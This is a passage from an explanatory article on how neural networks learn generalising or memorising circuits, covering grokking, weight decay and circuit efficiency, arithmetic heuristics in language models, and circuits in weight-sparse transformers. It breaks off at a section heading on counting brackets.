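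Suppose that a circuit's output equals its squared norm multiplied by a constant *a*, and that the weight decay penalty equals the squared norm. For an output of 8, the penalty is then 2 for an efficient circuit with *a* = 4, and 8 for an inefficient circuit with *a* = 1. If a network starts with only the inefficient circuit, moving one unit of output to the efficient one lowers the first circuit's penalty by 1 and raises the second's by 0.25. The total penalty falls by 0.75, while the total output and the training loss stay the same. Gradient descent can continue in this way until the efficient circuit produces the whole output and the penalty has fallen from 8 to 2.

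The inefficient circuit does not always disappear. If a circuit's output were proportional to its parameter norm instead of the square of the norm, each further unit of output from the same circuit would add more to the weight penalty than the last. In the solution with the smallest penalty, the inefficient circuit would then still produce a small share of the output. Varma and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the inefficient circuit can either disappear or persist.

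According to Varma and colleagues, grokking occurs when a network can learn both a memorising and a generalising circuit, and the generalising one is more efficient but slower to learn. They tested this with two lookup tables. Both held the right answers for the training examples, and one, the generalising table, also held them for the test examples. Training could adjust only the strength of each table. The test loss fell late, as in grokking. It never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient, and it fell without a delay, together with the training loss, when both tables learned at the same speed.

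It is still unclear why generalising circuits are slower to learn. Nanda and colleagues suggest that each part of such a circuit is of little use until the other parts work. The gradient for each part would then be weak at first and grow as the others improve.

### The critical dataset size

A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for a new training example, so its weights do not need to grow. A memorising circuit has to store the example, so it needs more weight to produce the same logits. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that producing an output of 8 takes 2 units of weight in the generalising circuit, regardless of the amount of data, and 0.002 units per training example in the memorising circuit. With 4,000 examples, the memorising circuit needs 8 units, so the generalising circuit is more efficient. With 500 examples, the memorising circuit needs only 1 unit and is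 the more efficient of the two. They need equal weight at the critical dataset size D, where 0.002 × D = 2, so D = 1,000.

The same trade-off determined whether a list of parities or an XOR circuit was the shorter message, but there it was measured in bits. Making weight decay ten times stronger multiplies the penalties on the memorising and generalising circuits by ten, so the critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay.

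Varma and colleagues tested these ideas on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and found that the norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples. Networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit needed the same norm at every dataset size. But the norms varied considerably between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

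The theory also predicts that a network will lose its generalising circuit if it continues training on too few examples. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs and then on a small subset of them. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though the networks had already trained on every example in it. They call this effect ungrokking. As predicted, the threshold was the same at different strengths of weight decay. Ungrokking also occurred in many of the other tasks they tried. It is the strongest evidence for the theory, because nobody had reported it before the theory predicted it.

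Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and the network might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 randomly initialised networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples each. In at least six, test accuracy rose late and ended at a middling level, which the researchers call semi-grokking. This evidence is weaker, because the theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it, and some runs might have changed further. One network with 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs before it reached 100%.

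The threshold also depends on the network's starting weights. Networks that had already grokked settled at a test accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept.

Short training runs can make the threshold look higher than it is. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise within 40,000 epochs when trained on 20% of the pairs, or about 2,550, but Varma and colleagues' networks generalised from fewer examples after millions of epochs. For addition modulo 53, Nanda and colleagues obtained grokking with a weight decay of 5 but not with 1. This seems to contradict the theory, but training time may explain it too.

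### Do generalising circuits have fewer components?

The studies measured different things, as the table shows, so these results don't establish that generalising circuits are the same as circuits with few components. The table's last row is a 2026 study that tested the connection directly.

| Study | Components in the generalising circuit | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Most of the 512 neurons, but only 5 frequencies | Total falls as the circuit forms |
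| *A Tale of Two Circuits* | 6 or 8 of 1,000 neurons | Grows in these neurons and decays in the others |
| Varma and colleagues | No count | For a given logit, constant as the dataset grows |
| Sager and colleagues | About 154 or 254 of 256 neurons, depending on the training method | Nearly the same in both cases |

A circuit with a low weight norm can still use many neurons. A ReLU neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 outputs 1 for an input of 1, and its squared norm is 2. A hundred neurons with incoming and outgoing weights of 0.1 produce the same total output, 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, and have the same total squared norm, 100 × (0.1² + 0.1²) = 2. Weight decay based on the squared norm therefore penalises one neuron and a hundred neurons equally.

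Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31. They measured how evenly work was spread across the first layer's neurons by dividing the square of the sum of the neurons' outgoing weight norms by the sum of the squared norms. The result is 256 if all the norms are equal and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. It was about 154 after ordinary training with Adam, and rose to 254 when they rescaled the gradients of the layer's neurons to the same length without changing their directions.

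Both kinds of network used the same trigonometric algorithm, and their training loss and total weight norm differed by only a few percent. Test accuracy was slightly lower with the rescaled gradients (97.6% instead of 99.8%). By a measure that also included the neurons' activity, the share of the layer in use was 34% and 81%, so the figure of 254 overstates how evenly the work was spread.

In the ordinary runs, the circuit became more concentrated before the network generalised. The effective number of neurons fell from about 255 when the network first fitted the training data to between about 150 and 170 when test accuracy reached 95%. The networks with rescaled gradients generalised without their circuits shrinking, so the ordinary runs alone don't show that shrinking caused the generalisation.

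The number of neurons did affect other properties. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, the spread-out circuits coped better when random neurons were deleted. The concentrated circuits could lose more neurons to deliberate pruning, and they adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting almost unused neurons.

The number of frequencies also depends on the training method. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay used two to five. Networks trained with dropout, which switched off a random half of the neurons at each step, used five to seven and still got more than 99.95% of the test pairs right.

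### Grokking without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues found no grokking when they removed weight decay, unless they replaced it with dropout. An ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to push many of them to zero, did not work as a replacement. They speculate that the ℓ1 penalty concentrates the computation in few neurons, while the trigonometric circuit needs many. However, *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) obtained grokking on modular addition with an ℓ1 penalty. The network was an MLP instead of a transformer, and the Euclidean norm of its weights rose while it generalised.

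Other experiments confirm that grokking depends heavily on the strength of weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that weight decay affected whether and when grokking occurred more than the architecture did. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), none of 20 runs grokked with a weight decay of 0.001 or 0.01, all 40 runs did with values from 0.1 to 1, and none of ten did with a value of 5. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the average time to grok from about 12,700 steps to 2,100.

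Even so, grokking can occur without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports it on modular addition and subtraction, while the weight norm rose throughout training. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also describes a model in which delayed generalisation occurs without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete for this reason. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a weaker bias towards efficient circuits, which would also explain why grokking is slower with less weight decay.

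Weight norm might affect grokking because it has to reach a particular value, or because it sets how long grokking takes. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by rescaling the weights after every step to keep the total norm fixed. The networks grokked at every norm in the main range tested, but took longer at higher ones. The time to grok was proportional to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the fixed norm divided by the norm at which a freely trained network groks. Raising the fixed norm from that value to 10% above it therefore multiplies the time by e^0.75, or about 2.1.

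Grokking therefore does not require the total norm to fall during training. This is compatible with the efficiency account, because a network with a fixed norm still produces larger logits if more of that norm goes to the efficient circuit. The relation changed in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales activations and is standard in language models, so it may not hold for language models.

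*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) proposes instead that weight decay helps by shrinking the norm, which lets the network keep changing its features. An update of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones, so shrinking the weights has an effect similar to raising the learning rate. Truong and colleagues found that the norm changed the time to grok by a factor of about 19, while the learning rate changed it by a factor of about 2, which suggests that the learning rate is not the whole explanation. They also cite an experiment in which a sparse subnetwork generalised faster than a dense network with the same norm, so the norm is probably not the whole explanation either.

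### Memorising and generalising in context

Language models can also memorise or generalise in a different sense through in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from their input without any change to their weights. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this in two-layer transformers that predict the next state in a sequence. Each sequence came from one of K Markov chains. Each chain was a random process with ten states, defined by a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state.

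A model can generalise to chains it has never seen by using what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. The circuit for this combines a previous token head in the first attention layer with an induction head in the second, like those in GPT-2 small.

Alternatively, the model can identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and use a stored copy of that chain's table. The first attention layer and MLP block encode each pair of neighbouring states, and the second attention layer averages the codes into a vector that identifies the chain. The second MLP block uses this vector and the current state to look up the probabilities of the next state. When Gibson and colleagues took the vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the model was processing another chain's sequence, the model's predictions followed the first chain's table.

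With fewer than about 94 chains, the model went on to memorise them. With between 94 and roughly 7,000, it first learned the generalising circuit and later replaced it with the memorising one, which predicts the training sequences better because it needs less context. Above 7,000, the model should keep generalising indefinitely, although this threshold is extrapolated from how long the switch took with fewer chains.

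Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between the memorising and generalising circuits. Slowing the generalising circuit roughly doubled this threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the model which chain its input came from raised the threshold tenfold. They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity, mainly in the second MLP block and the vector that identifies the chain.

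As in Varma and colleagues' account, more varied data favours the generalising circuit. But the thresholds here depend on speed and capacity instead of weight norm, and in the middle range the model generalises first and memorises later, the reverse of grokking. A model that passes a test of generalisation at one checkpoint may therefore fail it after more training. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) studies a similar loss of rules during language-model pretraining. It uses the amount of data relative to model size, and how often the data supports a rule, to predict which rules survive.

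The number of blocks would be a poor indicator of which circuit memorises. The memorising circuit uses both attention layers and both MLP blocks, while the generalising circuit relies mainly on the attention layers. Increasing the number of chains from 100 to 1,000 adds no blocks to the memorising circuit, although the tables it has to store grow from 10,000 probabilities to 100,000.

The memorising design can also generalise. Gibson and colleagues found that it made near-optimal predictions for unseen chains in a simplified version of the model with many chains and a vector long enough to hold a full table (at least about 100 numbers). Whether a circuit memorises can therefore depend on what training has stored in it as well as on how its parts connect.

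### Do grokked circuits work on new facts?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, examined how far a generalising circuit generalises. Their task required the model to combine two facts. To answer "When was Barack's wife born?", for example, the model must recall that his wife is Michelle, the bridge entity, and then recall when she was born. They used 40,000 invented facts and trained transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. The training data included every fact on its own but left 2,000 of the facts out of the combined questions.

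The models fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge entity began to appear in the middle layers on questions about the 2,000 held-out facts, but the models learned to use it reliably only after a million steps. He and colleagues then trained other models on data that also paired each held-out fact with an ordinary one, in both positions. These models learned to answer through the bridge entity within 300,000 steps. He and colleagues argue that grokking connects more facts to an existing circuit rather than creating a new way of reasoning, because models already used this route for ordinary facts early in training.

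A model can also generalise late without having the circuit. When the extra questions used held-out facts only in the second position, test accuracy rose late, just as in grokking, but the model did not reach the correct answers through the bridge entity. He and colleagues call this fake grokking.

They then taught the models 2,000 new facts. Models with the real circuit could quickly answer combined questions in which the new fact came first. When the new fact came second, they often found the bridge entity but failed to give the answer, and they needed either another grokking phase or many more examples. The fake-grokked models memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones. All the models shared their weights across layers. In ordinary transformers, each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored in an early layer may not be available for the second step, and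 these transformers have difficulty with combined questions even after long training.

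## One general algorithm or many heuristics

A network that answers unseen questions correctly may have one mechanism that works for all of them, like the trigonometric circuit for modular addition. It may also have many heuristics, which are narrow rules that each raise the probability of the right answer on only some inputs. Heuristics fall between a general rule and a table of stored answers because each covers many inputs but not all.

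A network could solve 226 − 68 = 158 with three heuristics. The first responds to differences between 150 and 180 and adds 1 to the logit of every number in that range. The second does the same for 120 to 160. The third responds to differences that end in 8 and adds 1 to the logit of every number that ends in 8. The logit of 158 rises by 3 and no other logit rises by more than 2, so the network gives the right answer even though none of the heuristics performs subtraction.

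Each rule takes one line to describe, but the network needs rules for every range and every last digit, and their strengths must be set so that no wrong answer gets more total support than the right one. The collection can therefore have many components and a long description. It can still be simple by depth, because the rules can all run in parallel. Column subtraction has a short description but can need more sequential steps, since computing each digit may first require knowing whether the column to its right needed to borrow.

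### The argument that training merges circuits

Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, argues that gradient descent gradually replaces many shallow circuits with fewer general ones. A "general" circuit here is one that gives the right prediction on many training examples, whether or not it also works on new ones. The argument has four premises:

1. Each training example strengthens the circuits that get it right.
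2. A general circuit gets more examples right, so more examples strengthen it.
3. Updates from other examples erode a circuit, as do weight decay and random noise. A circuit that serves one example has to survive the updates from all the rest.
4. Shallow circuits are easier to form, so they appear first.

General circuits start later but eventually take over. In Pope's smallest example, a network that has to memorise two answers can use two attention heads that each store one, or a single head that stores both. Both designs would fail on new inputs, but both training examples strengthen the single head, while only one strengthens each of the separate heads.

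Merging could lead to real generalisation in stages. For multiplication modulo 97, plain multiplication is right whenever the product is below 97, and a circuit that subtracts 97 once is right for products from 97 to 193. Many such partial circuits could combine into one that first works out how many times to subtract 97. Pope proposed testing this by checking whether a few neurons become important for more and more predictions during training, but reported no results. Even a positive result would not show whether frequent strengthening was the cause.

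Later work on grokking supports the conclusion better than the premises. A general circuit does take over, but in *A Tale of Two Circuits* it did not develop from the neurons that dominated during memorisation, which looks more like replacement than merging. Ungrokking is a bigger problem for the second premise, because memorised answers displace a general circuit that still gets every training example right. If the number of examples supporting a circuit decided the outcome, the general circuit should survive.

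### Shah's account and the cost of switching

Rohin Shah, who later worked with Varma on circuit efficiency, had proposed a different explanation of grokking. A function that memorises is complicated, so training gets it only to, say, 95% confidence in the right answers. The general function is simpler and can easily reach 99%. After memorising, the network moves more or less at random until it gets close to the general function, and then its confidence quickly rises.

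Pope objected that test accuracy rose too slowly for a lucky discovery, taking about three-quarters of the training run in the original grokking experiments. Shah replied that the gradients are tiny once the network has memorised its data, so even a direct switch would be slow. He predicted that a much higher learning rate would speed up the switch once it had begun.

Tom Lieberum tried raising the learning rate on modular addition, and a tenfold increase shortened the grokking stage from 1,700 steps to about 150. On a harder task with permutations, no increase helped. In Pope's own runs, a tenfold increase prevented the network from generalising, while a fiftyfold increase made it generalise sooner. Shah concluded that the prediction had failed. Pope, however, had argued that faster convergence would not favour either account.

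Nanda and colleagues' measurements also count against the idea that training finds the general circuit by random search, since the generalising circuit in their network grew steadily for thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose. The two sides disagreed less about other networks. Shah thought that shallow circuits probably combine into general ones in most networks, including language models, and that grokking occurs only in tasks that offer no intermediate steps.

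Another objection applies to any account in which a general circuit replaces shallow ones. Removing a shallow circuit that contributes to correct answers would raise the loss, which gradient descent does not normally do. A network could therefore keep its heuristics even if a better algorithm exists.

If the network already contains both the heuristics and a more efficient algorithm, training can gradually shift the output from the heuristics to the algorithm without raising the loss, as in grokking. But this explains only how a network discards heuristics after the algorithm exists. The algorithm must first form alongside them, which requires spare components and something that makes its parts grow before it is complete.

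### The low-hanging fruit argument

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* gives reasons to think that a general algorithm often never forms. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the loss on the current batch. Once it has found a partial solution, refining that solution is easier than starting on a new one, even if the new one would be simpler in the end. A mechanism also becomes exponentially harder to find as the number of weights that must be right at once increases.

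To see what the last premise implies, suppose training picked each setting of a circuit at random, with a one-in-two chance of getting it right. A circuit with 10 settings would take about 1,000 tries to find. Two such circuits would take about 2,000 if each lowers the loss by itself, because training can find one and then the other. A single mechanism with 15 settings would take about 33,000 tries if it doesn't lower the loss until all 15 are right. The two small circuits are the more complex solution, with 20 settings in total, but training would find them about 16 times sooner. By this argument, networks should accumulate shallow circuits that work in parallel.

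By the same argument, a network should learn two solutions to the same task if both are about equally hard. The post tests this with images that combine a handwritten digit and a pattern, either of which determines the label. The network learned both solutions at similar rates, in separate modules. When the experimenters moved the weights in a direction that disabled one module and preserved the other, the loss on the full task rose, but only to about a tenth of the disabled module's loss.

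After a network has learned one module that solves the task, the gradient still favours learning a second, because the second reduces the loss further. Suppose each module recognises 90% of the images with certainty and guesses among ten labels on the rest, and that the two modules fail independently. One module alone has a loss of 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23. With both, only 1% of images remain unrecognised, and the loss falls to 0.023.

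In a second experiment, on modular addition, the circuits for different frequencies mostly formed one after another, but often two or three formed at almost the same time. The post acknowledges that this would be unlikely if the search were purely greedy. Neither experiment tests the argument's boldest claim, because neither task had a simpler single mechanism that training could have missed.

In both arguments, shallow circuits form first. The arguments differ on what happens after those circuits have reduced the loss, which depends on whether the steps towards a general circuit are useful by themselves.

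### Subset parity: an algorithm without useful steps

When a network has to learn which bits a parity depends on, finding only some of them doesn't improve its accuracy. If the relevant bits are the first three, the parity of the first two matches the right answer exactly half the time, so a network that has found only those two does no better than guessing.

The post *the subset parity learning problem* explains why gradient descent fails to learn a parity when the relevant bits can be any of the 2^n subsets of n bits. The parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, so the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is right. For most subsets, the useful part of the gradient is smaller by a factor of about √(2^n), or about 10^15 for 100 bits. Random variation between batches hides a signal this weak. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, prove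 that certain deep learning algorithms fail in this way. They measure how well one function in a class predicts another on average, and for parities this falls exponentially with the number of bits.

The solution is simple, and linear algebra can identify the relevant bits among 100 from about 200 examples by treating each example as an equation. Gradient descent struggles to find it because there is no sequence of improvements to follow. It can still find small subsets, as it did in the network that learned three relevant bits out of 40. According to the post, a curriculum with intermediate tasks could make larger subsets learnable.

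Training therefore may not find an algorithm even if it has few components or a short description. The algorithm must also be divisible into parts that each lower the loss, which is always true of a set of heuristics.

### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J solve arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number is a single token. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. When the researchers ablated everything outside this circuit, its faithfulness was 0.96.

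Within those blocks, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four operators. About 45% of the important neurons for one operator did not matter for any other. A lookup table with one neuron per addition problem would need far more than 3,200 neurons, since about 500,000 pairs of numbers have a sum of at most 1,000.

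Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to heuristics in four steps:

1. They recorded the neuron's activation for every pair of operands.
2. For rules about the result, they multiplied each activation by the logit that the neuron's output weights give to the correct answer, which shows how much the neuron helps on that pair.
3. They took the pairs with the highest values and compared them with the pairs that a candidate heuristic should cover.
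4. If the overlap exceeded 0.6, they counted the neuron as implementing the heuristic. One neuron could match several.

The candidates included ranges, remainders, digit patterns and equal operands. This procedure classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. In 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active when the difference is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a single operand, for instance when it is even, and pass this information to later layers.

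To check that the labels were meaningful, Nikankin and colleagues ablated all neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that the heuristic covers, and by less on other prompts. They then chose neurons separately for each prompt, using only the operands and the correct result to decide which heuristics should apply. Ablating these neurons reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

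The prompts Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons together gave slightly less support to the correct answer. Missing heuristics therefore did not cause its mistakes.

Nikankin and colleagues also used Pythia's checkpoints to test whether the heuristics were a passing stage. From step 23,000, the first checkpoint tested with good arithmetic, to step 143,000, the model gradually acquired its final heuristics, and ablating them was harmful throughout. At the earlier checkpoints, the neurons that kept their role to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. The researchers found no sign of an earlier mechanism or of a later switch to a general one, as the low-hanging fruit argument would predict. A longer training run might have produced such a switch.

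People defined the heuristic types by looking at the activation patterns, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that this can impose human categories on a model. They also note that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

### The same models, read as a clock

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that these models represent a number by its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line. For example, 27 is seven-tenths of the way round the circle of period 10. They call this representation a helix and propose that the models add numbers by rotating it, as Nanda and colleagues' small transformer does on its circles.

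In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two operands' helices to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 convert it into logits. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced an operand's representation with the fitted helix, they restored 7.21 logits of support for the right answer, compared with 8.34 for the original representation. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, and they allow that the clock may be one method among several. Its causal role was weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

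The two accounts overlap at the level of neurons. A neuron that responds when the sum ends in 4 counts as a remainder heuristic in one study and as a reading of the period-10 circle in the other. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar combination, in which slow waves represent the approximate size of the answer and fast waves represent properties such as whether the answer is even. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports separate pathways for approximate and precise information in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

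Imperfect accuracy does not rule out a general algorithm either. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the models' errors with the reliability of a true algorithm, but a clock algorithm can also make mistakes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that answers next to the right one also get high scores, so a little noise can make a wrong answer score highest.

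More recent studies suggest that the heuristics, if they are heuristics, are less narrow than they first appeared. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems in three Llama 3 models, and found a small set of neurons that matter in all three formats. It then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

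This transfer is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the neurons come from the layers where the answer forms, and the copied activations may just contain the finished answer. Naganna and colleagues also found that only 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats, though the labels overlapped well above chance. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a different kind of reuse, in which Llama applies ordinary base-10 addition to concepts that repeat in a cycle. But not all numerical tasks seem to share such a mechanism. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports separate heuristics for numbers and for units.

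### Many rules from one recipe

Narrow rules can also share a structure, so that one short recipe generates them all. The Chinese remainder theorem is a simple example. If a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A network could have one detector for each possible remainder, 20 in all. Each detector is a narrow rule, but together they carry out an exact algorithm with a one-line description.

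*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that trained networks use an approximate version of this. In the paper's model, each neuron has one frequency and raises the logits of a chain of evenly spaced answers. For addition modulo 113, a neuron with frequency 14 raises the logits of 57 answers spaced 8 apart, wrapping around after 112, and lowers the rest. Neurons with other frequencies raise the logits of other chains, and the right answer is the one the chains have in common.

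They also prove how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough. By their formula, six give at least a 90% chance that every wrong answer modulo 113 scores at least 10% lower than the right one. For a modulus a thousand times larger, 11 are enough. In experiments with MLPs and transformers, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. McCracken and colleagues conclude that mechanisms earlier researchers treated as different algorithms are versions of the same one.

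Llama's addition seems to have a similar structure. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* reports that the model computes 6 + 8 as several small sums at once, each on its own circle. The results include 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10, and further circles distinguish 14 from 4. This computation would look like many separate remainder rules to a researcher who examined single neurons, but like one procedure repeated for different periods to a researcher who examined the circles.

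The number base affects whether this structure appears. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained on six-digit addition in different bases. In base 10, a simple classifier could read remainders for 2, 5 and 10 from the model's activations, and in base 15 it could read them for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, it did no better than chance. The paper attributes this to the fact that 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor, which gives the model separate smaller problems to learn, while 16 does not. If that is right, these models learned a shared structure where the task could be split into easier parts, which fits the low-hanging fruit argument even though the result is an algorithm.

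### Algorithms and heuristics side by side

Some networks clearly use both a general algorithm and a heuristic. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained language models to follow a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. Some models learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements in groups and then combine the groups, much as a tree of XOR gates computes parity. Others first used a heuristic, tracking whether the current arrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps to reach. No arrangement can be reached both ways, so this rules out half of the possible arrangements (60 of 120 for five objects). These models then used the grouping algorithm to choose among the rest.

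Board games and puzzles provide examples of both. Nikankin and colleagues cite work in which a model learned to predict legal moves using many heuristics. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a sparse circuit that accounts for the most common forced placement in a puzzle and builds on a representation organized around the puzzle's constraints rather than its individual cells.

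In chess, heuristics can override an algorithm. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network that proposes moves in the engine Leela Chess Zero. Earlier work had shown that this network looks ahead by representing later moves in a winning line and using them to choose the first. Sandmann and colleagues read out the network's preferred move after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the move read out from a middle layer was the winning one but the final output was not. Using the same criteria, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

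The look-ahead worked normally in the puzzles the network failed. However, 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations against that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. Predicting a network's output therefore requires knowing both which algorithm it contains and how strongly its heuristics influence the result.

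### What would tell them apart

A general algorithm differs from a bag of heuristics in how much information it takes to specify all the rules together. Both accounts predict that single neurons will respond to ranges and remainders and that these neurons will matter, so confirming either prediction does not distinguish the two.

By that standard, the clock account of GPT-J is not yet compact. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected 4,587 neurons and described each one with a formula that has 27 adjustable numbers, about 124,000 in total. Replacing the neurons' real values with these formulas preserved roughly 75% of their performance. The result would be stronger if most of the 27 numbers could be predicted from a few shared settings, so that an experimenter could write the neurons' weights by hand, as Olah and colleagues did for a curve detector. The many rules would amount to one algorithm if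 the model still added correctly with those weights, whereas "bag of heuristics" would be the better description if every neuron needed its own settings.

A second test would be to train a model on addition but leave out every sum between 150 and 180. Rules learned separately for each range probably would not cover the gap, but a mechanism that rotates circles should work there without further training, provided the training data included those numbers in other sums.

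Longer numbers are a harder version of the same test. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applied an auxiliary training method to Llama-3.2-1B. This made the last digit of a sum easier to read from the model's activations, raising readout accuracy from 12.7% to 84.8%. The accuracy of the model's answers still collapsed on numbers with more digits. The model had learned a feature that an addition algorithm would need, but not a procedure that could use it for numbers of any length.

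## Training networks to have smaller circuits

Llama3-8B uses thousands of neurons for each arithmetic operator, and GPT-2 small uses 26 heads to name an indirect object. Ordinary training put little pressure on these models to use fewer components. It rewarded accurate predictions, and weight decay can penalise a computation equally whether it uses one neuron or a hundred. The circuits might be large because the behaviours need many components, or only because training didn't penalise spreading the work across them. Researchers can test this by penalising extra components and checking whether the behaviour survives with fewer. Elimadi's adversarial training shrank a circuit at strict faithfulness targets, but only as a side effect. Other methods aim for small circuits directly.

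### Models with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron takes input from every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of these connections. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it larger than one of the kept weights. The models started with all their weights, and the share kept fell over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

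With so few connections, a model that spreads one concept over many neurons has fewer connections left for everything else. Gao and colleagues also gave each model a ready-made table of bigram predictions, so that it would not use its few weights on them.

The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens. They counted very small components. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads one number from the residual stream or writes one to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

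To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every node a switch. A switched-off node is fixed at its average activation over the training data. They then trained the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of active nodes. A switch has no useful gradient, because a small change in its setting usually does nothing, so they used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

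The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted. The search removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge. Ten neurons that read the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model but may have only a few in a sparse one.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with small models trained on simple stories and counted nodes instead. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop to end a sentence, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller.

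### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and the same is true of single quotes. The sparse model's circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP block, two neurons respond to the opening quote. One is positive for both kinds of quote, so it marks where the string began. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
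2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to attend and the second neuron's signal to decide what to copy. At the end of the string, it attends to the opening quote and copies its type, which raises the logit of the matching quote.

Gao and colleagues found that each circuit could perform its task when every other node was held at its average, and that removing a circuit from the intact model severely damaged performance. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, 32 of which play no part in this task.

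The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and worked them out by hand in about a day each. One of these circuits tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its type. When the name comes up again, a second head finds the matching copy and retrieves the type. The previous token and induction heads in GPT-2 small work together in much the same way. Circuits for more complex tasks still had concepts spread over several nodes.

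### Counting brackets

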